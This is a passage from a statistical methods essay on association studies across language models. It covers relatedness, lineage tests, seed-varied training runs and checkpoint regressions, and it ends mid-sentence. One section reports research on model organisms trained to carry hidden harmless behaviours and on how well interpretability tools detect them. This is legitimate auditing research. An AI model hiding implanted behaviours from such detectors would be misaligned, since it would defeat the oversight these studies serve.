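Relatedness also makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose n models come in families of m, and the scores of any two members of a family have correlation r, while scores in different families are independent. If each score has variance s², the variance of the average score is

s²(1 + (m − 1)r) / n

Independent models would give s²/n, so the n related models carry as much information about the average as

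n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For 100 models in two families with r = 0.5, this is 100 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 3.9, or about 4. More fine-tunes from the same families hardly help, because as m grows n_eff approaches the number of families divided by r, which here is exactly 4. A different choice of models helps a great deal. With the same r, 100 models in ten families of ten count as 18, and 100 models in 50 families of two count as 67.

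The formula concerns an average. For the slope that relates a feature to a behaviour, r has to be replaced by the product of two correlations, one for the feature and one for the errors in the behaviour. A feature that varies freely within families therefore loses little precision to clustering, while one that is constant within each family loses the full amount. In the example above, 64% of the variance in the feature lies between the families, and 36% of the variance in the behaviour. Treating these shares as the within-family correlations, the 100 models count as

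100 / (1 + 49 × 0.64 × 0.36) = 8.1

Dividing χ² by the same factor of 12.3 reduces it to 1.9 (p = 0.17). Even this result overstates the evidence, because two families are far too few to estimate how much families vary.

### Measuring relatedness from records, weights and training order

Researchers usually have to work out which models are related, and developers' records are the natural place to start. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a family tree in which every model except the root has exactly one parent, and assumes that no generation is missing. Real families may not meet either condition, because merged models have two parents and developers can delete a model, keep it private or fail to name it as a parent. Documentation also gets shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a child model's description on Hugging Face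 is about half as long as its parent's.

Training records can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues planned to use a published set of Pythia models that supposedly differed in their starting weights, but discovered that the starting weights were the same, so they trained two replacements.

If the weights are public, researchers can test directly whether one model descends from another. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that the units in a layer have no natural order. If the random starting weights had put the same units in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. So units with the same index do not correspond across seeds, whereas each unit in a fine-tuned model still resembles its counterpart in the parent.

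The test measures the cosine similarity between every unit in a layer of one model and every unit in the same layer of the other, then finds the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity. This matching is a random shuffle if the models are independent, but if one descends from the other, most units match the unit with the same index. A rank correlation between the matched indices gives a p-value for each layer, and Fisher's method combines these p-values across layers.

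Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. This was true even for Llemma, a mathematics model with 750 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) of training than Llama 2, an increase of more than a third. A second version of the test can compare models with different architectures and examine one layer at a time. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Two models can therefore be related in the layer that contains a feature but not in other layers.

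The null hypothesis, however, concerns only the starting weights. Two models with different seeds count as independent even if they trained on the same data or one is a distilled copy of the other. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by training two models of the OLMo architecture on one dataset with different starting weights and data orders. After 18 billion tokens, their two main tests gave p-values of 0.82 and 0.14, so neither rejected independence. That is the right result for checking whether a company has copied another's weights. But it would be a mistake to treat the two models as unrelated in an association study, since anything they both learned from the dataset can confound the result.

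*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for descent without access to the suspected descendant's weights. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so a descendant should assign higher probabilities to text from late in its ancestor's training. If the ancestor's developer shuffled the data, an independent model should not show this pattern. Among more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, all but six gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower. The test requires the ancestor's training data in their original order, which few developers publish. It can also miss shared training data. Two Pythia models trained on nearly the same text in different orders showed almost no correlation, so the test would count them as independent.

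### Measuring relatedness from outputs

Yax and colleagues treat a language model as geneticists treat a population. They take lines from mathematical or computer code texts, cut them off partway, and have each model continue them many times. A prompt g plays the part of a gene, and the first four characters of the continuation, a, the part of an allele (one of the variants of a gene). With P_A(a|g) for the frequency of continuation a in model A, the similarity of two models is

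S(A, B) = Σ P_A(a|g)·P_B(a|g) / √(Σ P_A(a|g)² · Σ P_B(a|g)²)

where each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. S is 1 for models with identical frequencies and 0 for models that never give the same continuation. They found that 128 prompts with 32 continuations each were a good compromise between cost and accuracy. Standard software for evolutionary trees, applied to −log S, recovered the known tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B. They then applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and it mostly sorted them into their known families.

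Output similarity reflects every source of relatedness at once, including shared data and teachers, but it is an unreliable guide to descent. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own fine-tune. Zhu and colleagues compared next-word probabilities and found that Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two models with independent starting weights were. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 18 image generators of known ancestry and reported a rank correlation of only 0.46 between the distance separating their fingerprints and the number of steps between them on the family tree.

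For an association study, though, descent is only a means to an end. What matters is whether two models' errors are correlated after accounting for the feature. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, come close to measuring this. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart. Writing C for compressed length, the distance between responses x and y is

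(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

They recomputed the distance after shuffling the bytes in each response, then subtracted the distance predicted from the shuffled versions. The remainder reflects the order and structure of the text, beyond its length and choice of characters.

The 38 models form 703 pairs. Pairs whose responses differed more gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, with accuracy and differences in meaning held constant. The average partial rank correlation was −0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to −0.12). It shrank to −0.13 and −0.11 with two better methods of measuring meaning, so the effect is modest. When Tieman and Markou removed each model's general tendencies from both measures, the correlation was −0.26, slightly stronger than the original −0.22, which suggests that the effect depends on how two models relate to each other. Since the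 models came from 20 providers, sampling one model per company does not guarantee independent errors. Tieman and Markou suspect that shared data, similar designs and perhaps distillation explain the similarity, but they did not test this.

Studies of pairs have their own version of the sample-size problem, because each of the 38 models appears in 37 pairs. If the value for a pair is the sum of two model effects with variance σ_g² and a pair effect with variance σ_e², then for M models the variance of the average over all pairs is

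4σ_g²/M + σ_e² / (M(M − 1)/2)

Suppose the two variances are equal, so that two thirds of the variation between pairs comes from single models. Tieman and Markou estimated similar shares, 59% for their diversity score and 61% to 85% for shared errors. With 38 models, treating the 703 pairs as independent would make the standard error of the average about five times too small. Tieman and Markou therefore compute their confidence intervals by resampling models.

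### Building a relatedness matrix

These measurements can supply the matrix K that the mixed models and principal components of the previous section require. Suppose A1 and A2 are fine-tunes of one base model and B1 and B2 are fine-tunes of another, and that the developers of B2 also trained it on text written by A1. With invented values for the strength of each link, the matrix might be

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
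|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If these are the correlations between the models' scores, the effective sample size for an average is the sum of all entries in the inverse of the correlation matrix, which is 2.48 for this table. Without the link through the teacher it would be 2.67, which matches the formula for equal families.

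Nobody knows the right values in advance. One solution is to build a separate matrix for each channel and let the mixed model estimate how much each contributes:

u ~ N(0, s₁²K_weights + s₂²K_data + s₃²K_teacher + s₄²K_recipe)

A survey with only a few families cannot estimate four variances well. The matrices will also often overlap, because models with a common base usually share data too.

The entries of K must also measure how closely two models are related. The p-values from Zhu and colleagues' test don't, because they are practically zero both for a parent and child and for two distant cousins. The test can still show which models belong in the same block. K must also have no negative eigenvalues, or it cannot be a covariance matrix. The similarities in PhyloLM meet this condition because they are cosines. For distances d along a family tree, exp(−d/c) meets it for any positive constant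 c, but a matrix filled in by hand may not.

Distance on the tree may be a poor measure of how similar two models are. Under the Brownian model behind Felsenstein's method, two siblings are two steps apart and should resemble each other less than either resembles its parent. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resemble each other more, apparently because people who fine-tune a model tend to change it in similar ways. They compared descriptive tags, such as licence, language and task, so it is not yet known whether features and behaviour follow the same pattern. If they do, a matrix based on tree distance will understate how alike siblings are.

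A more serious problem with building the matrix from outputs is that the behaviour under study is itself an output. Suppose researchers looking for features related to refusal measure relatedness by comparing models' answers to harmful requests. Models will then appear related if they respond alike, whatever their ancestry. The first principal component of K will be roughly the refusal score, and a regression that includes it will leave nothing for the feature to explain.

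The loss can be large even when the overlap is partial. Suppose a feature really does affect a behaviour, with a correlation of 0.6 and no confounding at all. Suppose also that the main axis of output similarity is a noisy copy of the behaviour, with a correlation of 0.9. The axis then has a correlation of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 with the feature. If researchers adjust for it, the slope in standard units falls from 0.6 to

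(0.6 − 0.54 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.54²) = 0.16

Geneticists have a mild form of this problem, because the variant under test contributes to K, so they often compute K without that variant's whole chromosome. The equivalent here is to measure similarity on prompts far from the behaviour, but that may not be enough. Yax and colleagues used prompts from different sources than their benchmarks, and similarity still predicted about half of the variance in benchmark scores, even for held-out model families. Some of that half is presumably confounding by ancestry, and some may be the effect of features that researchers want to find, but they cannot separate the two using the matrix. A matrix based on weights and documented training data is safer, though it will miss undisclosed teachers. Reporting results with both kinds of matrix would at least show how much the results depend on the choice.

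### Features that never vary within a family

No relatedness matrix can help if every member of a family has the same value of the feature. Suppose a survey covers four families of 50 models each. Every model in two of the families has the feature and shows the behaviour, while no model in the other two has the feature or shows the behaviour. An ordinary test on all 200 models would give a misleadingly small p-value.

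A valid permutation test has to shuffle whole families, because the feature varies only between them. There are six ways to choose which two of the four families have the feature, and only one matches the behaviour perfectly. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/6, however many fine-tunes the researchers add. If they measure the feature and the behaviour exactly, rather than recording only whether each is present, and both put the four families in the same order without ties, p can fall to 1/24.

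Adding families helps much more. With an even split, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20 for six families and 1/70 for eight. To pass a threshold of 0.05 divided by 10,000 features, even a perfect association needs at least 21 families. Few surveys will have 21 families with separate weights, data and teachers.

A significant association would not identify the responsible feature either, because every feature that distinguishes the same families has the same p-value, as do the 201 bacterial mutations that always occur together. Researchers would do better to look for exceptions, such as a fine-tune that has lost the feature while its siblings have kept it, or to test the association in a new family.

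### The training recipe as a stratum

Models that share a base model and a behaviour can also differ systematically because developers taught them the behaviour in different ways. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this with model organisms, which are models trained to have some odd behaviour so that researchers can test methods for detecting it. They used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

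The study used seven methods to teach each behaviour. Three continue the training of a finished model, using example conversations, documents that describe the behaviour, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Three more do the same with unrelated data mixed in. The seventh includes the behaviour in the preference data used for the model's original training. The main collection has 61 models built on two small base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The amount of training was adjusted so that models with the same behaviour would show it about equally often, and nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the seventh method's result.

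The internal traces of the behaviour still differed widely. One measure was how often an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, could reveal the behaviour. Its success depended heavily on the training method, and the ranking of the methods changed with the behaviour and the base model. Models trained by the seventh method were usually among the hardest to read. Szablewski and colleagues also distilled 96 students from these models and from prompted ones, giving each student a different base model from its teacher's to avoid subliminal learning. At the same strength of behaviour, the oracle succeeded in 41% of cases with the directly trained models and 16% with students of trained teachers.

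By contrast, retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed the results very little. Three runs of one recipe can therefore agree closely and still reveal little about other recipes. However, this check covered only one behaviour, which the methods mostly read poorly.

In a survey, training recipe can confound in the same way as ancestry. If most models with a behaviour learned it from synthetic documents, and most models without it were trained differently, any trace left by synthetic documents will look like a feature of the behaviour. The two-family calculation applies, with recipes in place of families. Researchers who train their own models can avoid the problem by using every recipe to train models with and without the behaviour, then comparing models within each recipe. Those who survey released models can make this comparison only if developers disclose the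 recipes and some recipes produced both kinds of model. A real association may also exist under one recipe and not another. A pooled estimate then mostly reflects which recipes are popular.

The recipe also affects general ability. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the OLMo models with the logit lens, which translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary. The lens revealed the behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, and its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But the 19 models share one base model and cover only three behaviours and at most seven recipes, so they amount to far fewer than 19 independent observations.

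Wang and colleagues' other comparison is more convincing because it resembles a sibling study. They took 80 models that other researchers had trained to imitate example answers that followed hidden decision rules. They retrained each one from the same base model on the same rule, using preference pairs instead. They then related the change in the logit lens's success to the change in general ability, which cancels anything specific to the rule or the base model. The association persisted, and changes in ability and in the naturalness of the models' outputs accounted for about a quarter of the variance. However, other effects of the new recipe do not cancel, so the comparison cannot establish that the gain in ability made the rules easier to read.

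## Controlled experiments: many runs that differ only in their seed

Researchers who train their own models can give every run the same data, architecture and recipe, and change only the seed. All the runs then have the same lineage, and something that is constant across runs cannot be correlated with anything. Each score follows

yᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + u + eᵢ

where u is the combined effect of everything the runs share, such as a dataset with a lot of French in it. Since u is the same for every run, it shifts the intercept and leaves the slope b alone. The slope therefore needs no correction for relatedness, though it describes only this one recipe.

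Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine that a lot of research ignores random variation between training runs, which she considers a useful tool. If a structure and a behaviour are correlated across many random starting points, with everything else held constant, then they are probably linked, and she regards this as much stronger evidence than one finished model can give. Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds usually treat the effects of the seed as noise to average away. An association study uses those effects to test whether a structure and a behaviour vary together.

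### Two rules for strings of parentheses

The study Saphra had in mind appears to be the one by Li and colleagues, who trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data:

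- Equal-count: a string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested: a string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

The string `(())` satisfies both rules, `))` satisfies neither, and `)(` satisfies only equal-count. The training data contained no strings of this last kind, so a model could get every answer right with either rule. Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 strings that satisfy only equal-count. The behaviour score is the percentage of these that a model labels false, which is 100% for a model that follows the nested rule and 0% for one that follows equal-count.

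They trained models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. For each of these 18 settings, they combined five seeds for the starting weights with three for the order of the data, which gave 270 models. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but on unfamiliar ones 66 models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. The output of another 18 depended only on whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, which gives a score of about 55%.

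### Attention heads that predict the rule

At each position in a text, a model component called an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions up to that point. Each position's weight determines how much the head uses information from it. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end-of-string marker, where the model gives its answer.

Position j violates the nested rule if o(j) < c(j). A head tracks violations in a string if the weights at violating positions are all higher, or all lower, than every weight at the other positions. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. The feature in the association study is whether a model has at least one head that is hierarchical on familiar strings.

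Nearly all hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads consistently put more weight on violating positions. Sign-matching heads did so only if the last position in the string was a violation, and otherwise put more weight on the non-violating positions. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

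Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on unfamiliar strings, but only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head. A hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a model follows the nested rule, but its absence is weaker evidence against it. Earlier work had shown that a model can balance parentheses with almost uniform attention, so some models may not need a visible attention pattern.

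Li and colleagues also predicted the rule in models they had set aside. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nested model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where guessing would give 0.5. The attention statistics are five simple measures, such as the largest weight, that do not take nesting into account.

| Predictor | 120 models held out at random | One combination of depth and weight decay held out |
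|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predict the rule better than anything inside the model if researchers have already seen other models with the same settings. For a new combination of settings, they are nearly useless, but the heads still help predict the rule.

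### A second population of 79 language models

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. A model could form a question from "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules pick "does" in this sentence, but they pick different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The training data contained no questions on which the rules differ.

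The feature was an attention head in one of the first three of the six layers that put more than 0.2 of its weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head. They used the main-clause rule more often than the others (p = 0.007), and the difference generally remained significant when Li and colleagues varied the two thresholds.

From the precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) that they report, one can reconstruct the counts:

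| | Mostly main-clause rule | Mostly first-auxiliary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

Of the models with the head, 76% followed the main-clause rule, compared with 40% of those without it. This difference is real but helps prediction only modestly, since 67% of all the models followed that rule. These 79 models have the same architecture and training settings and differ essentially only in their seeds, so they are a cleaner example of Saphra's method than the 270 classifiers, whose settings vary.

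### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues tested whether the classifiers use their hierarchical heads by making every head in a model spread its weight evenly. They changed all heads at once so that every model received the same treatment, regardless of how many hierarchical heads it had. Models with violation-detecting heads then did worse on unfamiliar strings, as expected if those heads help to implement the nested rule, but models with sign-matching heads did better. Sign-matching heads therefore predict that a model will follow the nested rule, even though they suppress that rule. Li and colleagues found the same result, though weaker, when they changed one head at a time, and again when they replaced each head's weights with its average pattern.

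For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, but for the predictions they used familiar strings. The two classifications differ because a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings favour violations on unfamiliar ones. With heads classified on familiar strings, the intervention tended to lower accuracy for both types. The reversal still matters because heads classified on unfamiliar strings also predict the nested rule, but a researcher with only familiar data could not identify the heads that suppress it.

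The intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Across models, its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of 0.24, so each accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data but fail elsewhere. If so, a researcher who disables a head and sees no change on familiar data has learned little about what the head does on other data. In the language models, disabling the heads changed behaviour by less than a percentage point on average, even on unfamiliar sentences.

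They argue that a feature that predicts failure is useful whether or not it causes the failure, because users of a measuring instrument want to know under what conditions the instrument fails. This is an instrumentalist view, which values a scientific model for predicting observations. They also note that experiments on a model's parts are often compatible with several explanations, and that the preferred explanation may not hold on new data.

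The argument seems right, but a feature that merely accompanies a rule is informative only while training keeps producing the two together. A developer who penalised the attention pattern during training might remove the warning sign without removing the behaviour.

### Depth and weight decay as hidden strata

The 270 classifiers share their data and most of their recipe, but they are not a homogeneous sample. None of the 90 one-layer models has a hierarchical head, and none learned the nested rule. This alone would produce an association between the head and the rule in the pooled sample, just as differences between model families do in surveys of released models.

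Suppose that among the 180 deeper models, 120 have a head and 120 follow the nested rule. If the two are unrelated, we would expect 120 × 120 / 180 = 80 models to have a head and follow the rule.

| Invented data | Head and nested rule | Head only | Nested rule only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three layers | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| One layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Pooled | 80 | 40 | 40 | 110 |

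In the pooled data, 67% of models with a head follow the nested rule, compared with 27% of the others. The correlation is 0.4, which for 270 independent models gives p = 5 × 10⁻¹¹. But among models with the same number of layers, those with a head are no more or less likely to follow the rule than those without one.

Weight decay is a less obvious variable to stratify by. It made sign-matching heads more common, and it favoured the nested rule in two-layer models but the equal-count rule in three-layer models. A regression therefore needs a separate intercept for each combination of depth and weight decay, because one term for each would not remove the confounding. Width is less of a concern, since Li and colleagues found that the number of heads per layer had no significant effect on behaviour.

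They checked for these problems by splitting the models by depth and weight decay. All the two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned the nested rule. In each of the other five combinations with two or three layers, the median score of models without a hierarchical head was no higher than the lower quartile of models with one. They report significant differences for four groups of models, but depth and weight decay are both constant in only one of them, the three-layer models with a weight decay of 0.001.

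The held-out predictions offer another check. Whether a model has a hierarchical head doesn't depend on fitting to other models, so the head's 0.73 in the table is an average of comparisons within single combinations of depth and weight decay. Its 0.85 also includes comparisons between combinations, such as a three-layer model with a one-layer model. Chance is 0.5, so about a third of the head's apparent predictive value (0.12 of 0.35) came from differences between settings. The other 0.23 remains after stratification and is a substantial effect.

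A fully stratified analysis would estimate everything together:

y = aₖ + b·x + wᵢ + dⱼ + e

Here aₖ is a separate intercept for each of the 18 settings, and wᵢ and dⱼ are the effects of weight seed i and data order j. The regression would give a single within-setting estimate of b with a confidence interval. Letting b differ between settings would also show whether a hierarchical head is linked to behaviour in the same way in two-layer and three-layer models. The one-layer models would drop out of the estimate, because a within-setting comparison needs some models that have the feature and some that lack it.

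### Runs that share a weight seed or a data order

The terms wᵢ and dⱼ account for dependence among the 15 runs in a setting, since each weight seed is used in three of them and each data order in five. The whole study uses only three data orders, so 90 models saw the same strings in the same sequence.

To see how much this can matter, split the variance of the scores within one setting into a part due to the weight seed (σ_w²), a part due to the data order (σ_d²), and a part specific to each combination of the two (σ_wd²). The variance of the average over the 15 runs is

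σ_w²/5 + σ_d²/3 + σ_wd²/15

If the three parts are equal, this is a fifth of the total variance, and the 15 runs give only as much information as five independent ones. If only σ_wd² is nonzero, they give as much as 15 independent runs. As with families, a slope loses less precision unless the seeds affect both the feature and the behaviour.

Li and colleagues found that the starting weights and the data order mattered about equally. Changing either one alone often moved a model's score on unfamiliar strings by 10 percentage points or more, and sometimes by over 90. We can't infer the size of σ_wd² from this, because a large effect of data order could be the same for every weight seed or different for each.

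Some evidence suggests that sharing a data order makes language models with different starting weights barely more alike. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small models that predict text character by character. Models that differed in both starting weights and data order disagreed only about 4% more than models that differed in starting weights alone. But this is an average over all predictions, and a particular feature or rule could depend more on data order.

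The simplest design is to give each run a new weight seed and a new data order. A crossed design like that of Li and colleagues is better for finding which source of randomness matters, provided the analysis accounts for runs sharing a weight seed or a data order.

### What a seed randomises

Comparing training runs that differ only in their seed is similar to comparing siblings in genetics. However, chance directly determines which genetic variant a sibling inherits, while the seed determines only a run's starting weights and data order. The feature and the behaviour both develop from these, so the design randomises their causes and not the feature itself.

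Varying only the seed rules out explanations that lie outside the run, such as a difference in data, but not a common cause within the run. Suppose that some starting weights lead a model to represent nesting depth early in training. That representation might produce a hierarchical head and, separately, the nested rule. The two would then be correlated across seeds even if the head had no effect on the answer. The sign-matching heads could well be an example, as Li and colleagues conjecture that these heads may be side effects of learning the nested rule.

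A single seed can also control several things. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to act in small grid worlds, the seed sets the starting weights, the order of the training maps and the random choices the agent makes while learning. Researchers who keep one of these constant can rule it out as the common cause, but not the other two.

### Resampling both seeds and test items

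Every run in a study usually takes the same test, so chance enters through the choice of test items as well as through the seeds. Sellam and colleagues introduced a method for handling both, the Multi-Bootstrap, with their 25 BERT models in 2021. For n seeds and m test items, each round has three steps:

1. Draw n seeds at random from the n available, with replacement, so that some seeds occur twice and others not at all.
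2. Draw m test items in the same way.
3. Average the scores of the drawn seeds on the drawn items.

The spread of the averages over, say, 1,000 rounds estimates their uncertainty. If researchers have fine-tuned each model several times, they average over those fine-tunes within each seed. Five fine-tunes of each of the 25 BERT models make 125 models but only 25 independent runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) avoids this clustering by using one fine-tune per BERT model.

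Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender bias. They measured how strongly a model's tendency to link occupations with men or women correlates with actual employment figures. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, so a researcher with a single BERT model could have found almost no bias or a great deal. They then trained each model further on text with gendered pronouns swapped, which reduced the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. Because each altered model started from one of the originals, they could draw the same seeds for both groups in each round. This paired comparison gave p = 0.001.

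They also trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start. Their average correlation was 0.19, slightly lower than that of the further-trained models, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005, and resampling only the 60 occupations p = 0.05, so ignoring either source of chance would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

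The method can be adapted to an association study. Each round keeps a run's feature and score together and recomputes the slope b. An item that is equally hard for every run lowers all scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect b, but an item that is hard only for certain runs does affect it. With crossed seeds, it makes sense to draw weight seeds and data orders separately. However, Sellam and colleagues proved their result only for averages and conjectured that it extends to more complicated measures. The proof also assumes many seeds, which few studies have.

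### PolyPythias and its two failed runs

The MultiBERTs are all one size and cannot generate text the way current chatbots do. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extends the Pythia family, which is closer in design to those chatbots, with 45 new runs, nine for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Including the original runs, there are ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. Each seed changes both the starting weights and how the training documents are shuffled and packed together. For the 160-million size, *PolyPythias* also provides three models labelled as differing only in their data and three labelled as differing only in their starting weights. Such labels need checking, as Tang and colleagues found with other Pythia models.

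Average accuracy on standard tests hardly varied between seeds of the same size. Individual answers varied much more, with agreement between seeds settling at around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An association study therefore has little variation to explain if it scores behaviour by overall accuracy, and more if it scores behaviour by which questions a model gets right. Measures of gender bias varied more between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that unreliable tests are the reason.

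Two runs at the largest size, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in their training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and ended with clearly lower accuracy. To study them, van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their variance, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order, while the two failed runs fell back to earlier ones. The failed runs began to deviate long before their test scores dropped.

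The researchers then regressed each run's final performance on the number of checkpoints it had spent in each state. This small association study illustrates two hazards. First, the five counts always add up to the same total, so only four are free to vary. Second, with ten runs, four predictors of pure noise would on average explain 4/9, or 44%, of the variance. The 41%, 64% and 75% explained for the three smallest sizes are therefore weak evidence, and even 75% corresponds to p = 0.09.

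The figure was 99% for the largest size, but it depends on the failed runs. According to the regression's fitted values, seed 4 was 2.8 standard deviations below average and contributes about four fifths of the variance in performance. The result shows that the states can identify a failed run, but not that they can distinguish a good run from a slightly better one.

Failed runs can form hidden strata even when runs differ only in their seed. Suppose a jump in the loss shifts an otherwise unrelated feature and score by five standard deviations each in two of ten runs. The correlation across all ten runs is then about 0.8 (p = 0.005). Any feature the jump disturbs will appear linked to any behaviour it harms. Researchers should plot the data and report results with and without such runs, using an exclusion rule that doesn't depend on the association. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent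 Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), for example, leaves out one of five GPT-2 seeds because of a known fault.

### Larger and newer collections

The largest multi-seed collections consist of very small networks, including one with 1,000 seeds of a single image classifier. Delphi (2026), the newest suite of language models, has much larger networks but few seeds. Its models all follow a single recipe, and the largest has 25 billion parameters, according to Marin Community's model description *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. *Meta Models* (2026) reports 88 runs, with one run at the largest computing budget and three seeds at each of the two next-largest. Three runs can be ordered in six ways, so even a feature that ranks them perfectly by behaviour has a one-sided p-value of 1/6.

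Runs that differ only in their seed also end up more alike when the models are larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of five PolyPythias runs at each model size. The runs became more similar early on, while the models were learning how common each word is, and then diverged as the models began to use context. Larger models later became more similar again, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Predictions were most similar across seeds for frequent words and grammatical words such as "the", and least similar for rare words, so behaviours that depend on rare words may be better candidates for this kind of study.

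Disagreement between models falls slowly as model size increases. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it is proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ lies between 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%. Large models should still vary enough to study, and the main obstacle is the cost of training them.

One way to save money is to train a single model partway and then continue it several times with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what this sacrifices in their character-level models. If the runs share a fraction f of their training, the share of the disagreement that is lost is roughly

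0.857 × f^0.445

Twenty-five runs that share the first half of training use as much compute as 13 full runs, but lose 63% of the disagreement. Sharing only the first tenth loses 31% and saves less than a tenth of the compute. The results also apply only to runs that continue from that one partly trained model. Starting from several such models would make the results apply more widely, but the runs would then form families again, and researchers would have to compare them within each family.

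## Checkpoint studies: many measurements of one run

Researchers who can afford only one training run can still get many sets of weights by saving checkpoints. A Pythia run has 154 of them: the untrained model, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Measuring a feature and a behaviour score at each checkpoint produces a table that looks just like data from an association study.

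Each checkpoint inherits the weights of the one before and changes them slightly, and the checkpoints come in a fixed order. Checkpoints from one run are therefore neither independent models nor a random sample of models, and for a claim about the training procedure, the sample size is one. They can still show whether a feature and a behaviour changed together within a run, although an ordinary regression is a poor way to find out.

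### Why unrelated quantities move together

Most quantities that researchers measure tend to move in one direction during training. The loss falls, the weights grow and skills improve. If a feature and a behaviour score each have a correlation of 0.9 with the training step and no other connection, their correlation with each other is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The training step is a confounder here, as family membership is in a survey of released models.

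Quantities that wander without a trend cause a similar problem. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. With 50 observations per walk, a standard test at the 5% level found a significant relationship in 76% of pairs. They estimated that a slope would need to be 11.2 times its standard error, rather than the usual 2, to count as significant.

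Longer series make this worse for random walks. In *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998) found false positives in 77% of pairs of random walks with 100 observations and 98% of pairs with 10,000. They also simulated stationary series, whose statistical properties stay constant over time. When each value had a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, the false positive rate was about 52% at every length they tried.

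### How many observations a run is worth

Let r₁ be the correlation between a feature and its own previous value, and r₂ the same for the behaviour score. If both series are stationary and depend on their past only through the previous value, then values k checkpoints apart have correlations of r₁ᵏ and r₂ᵏ. If the two series are also unrelated, the correlation computed between them has a variance of approximately

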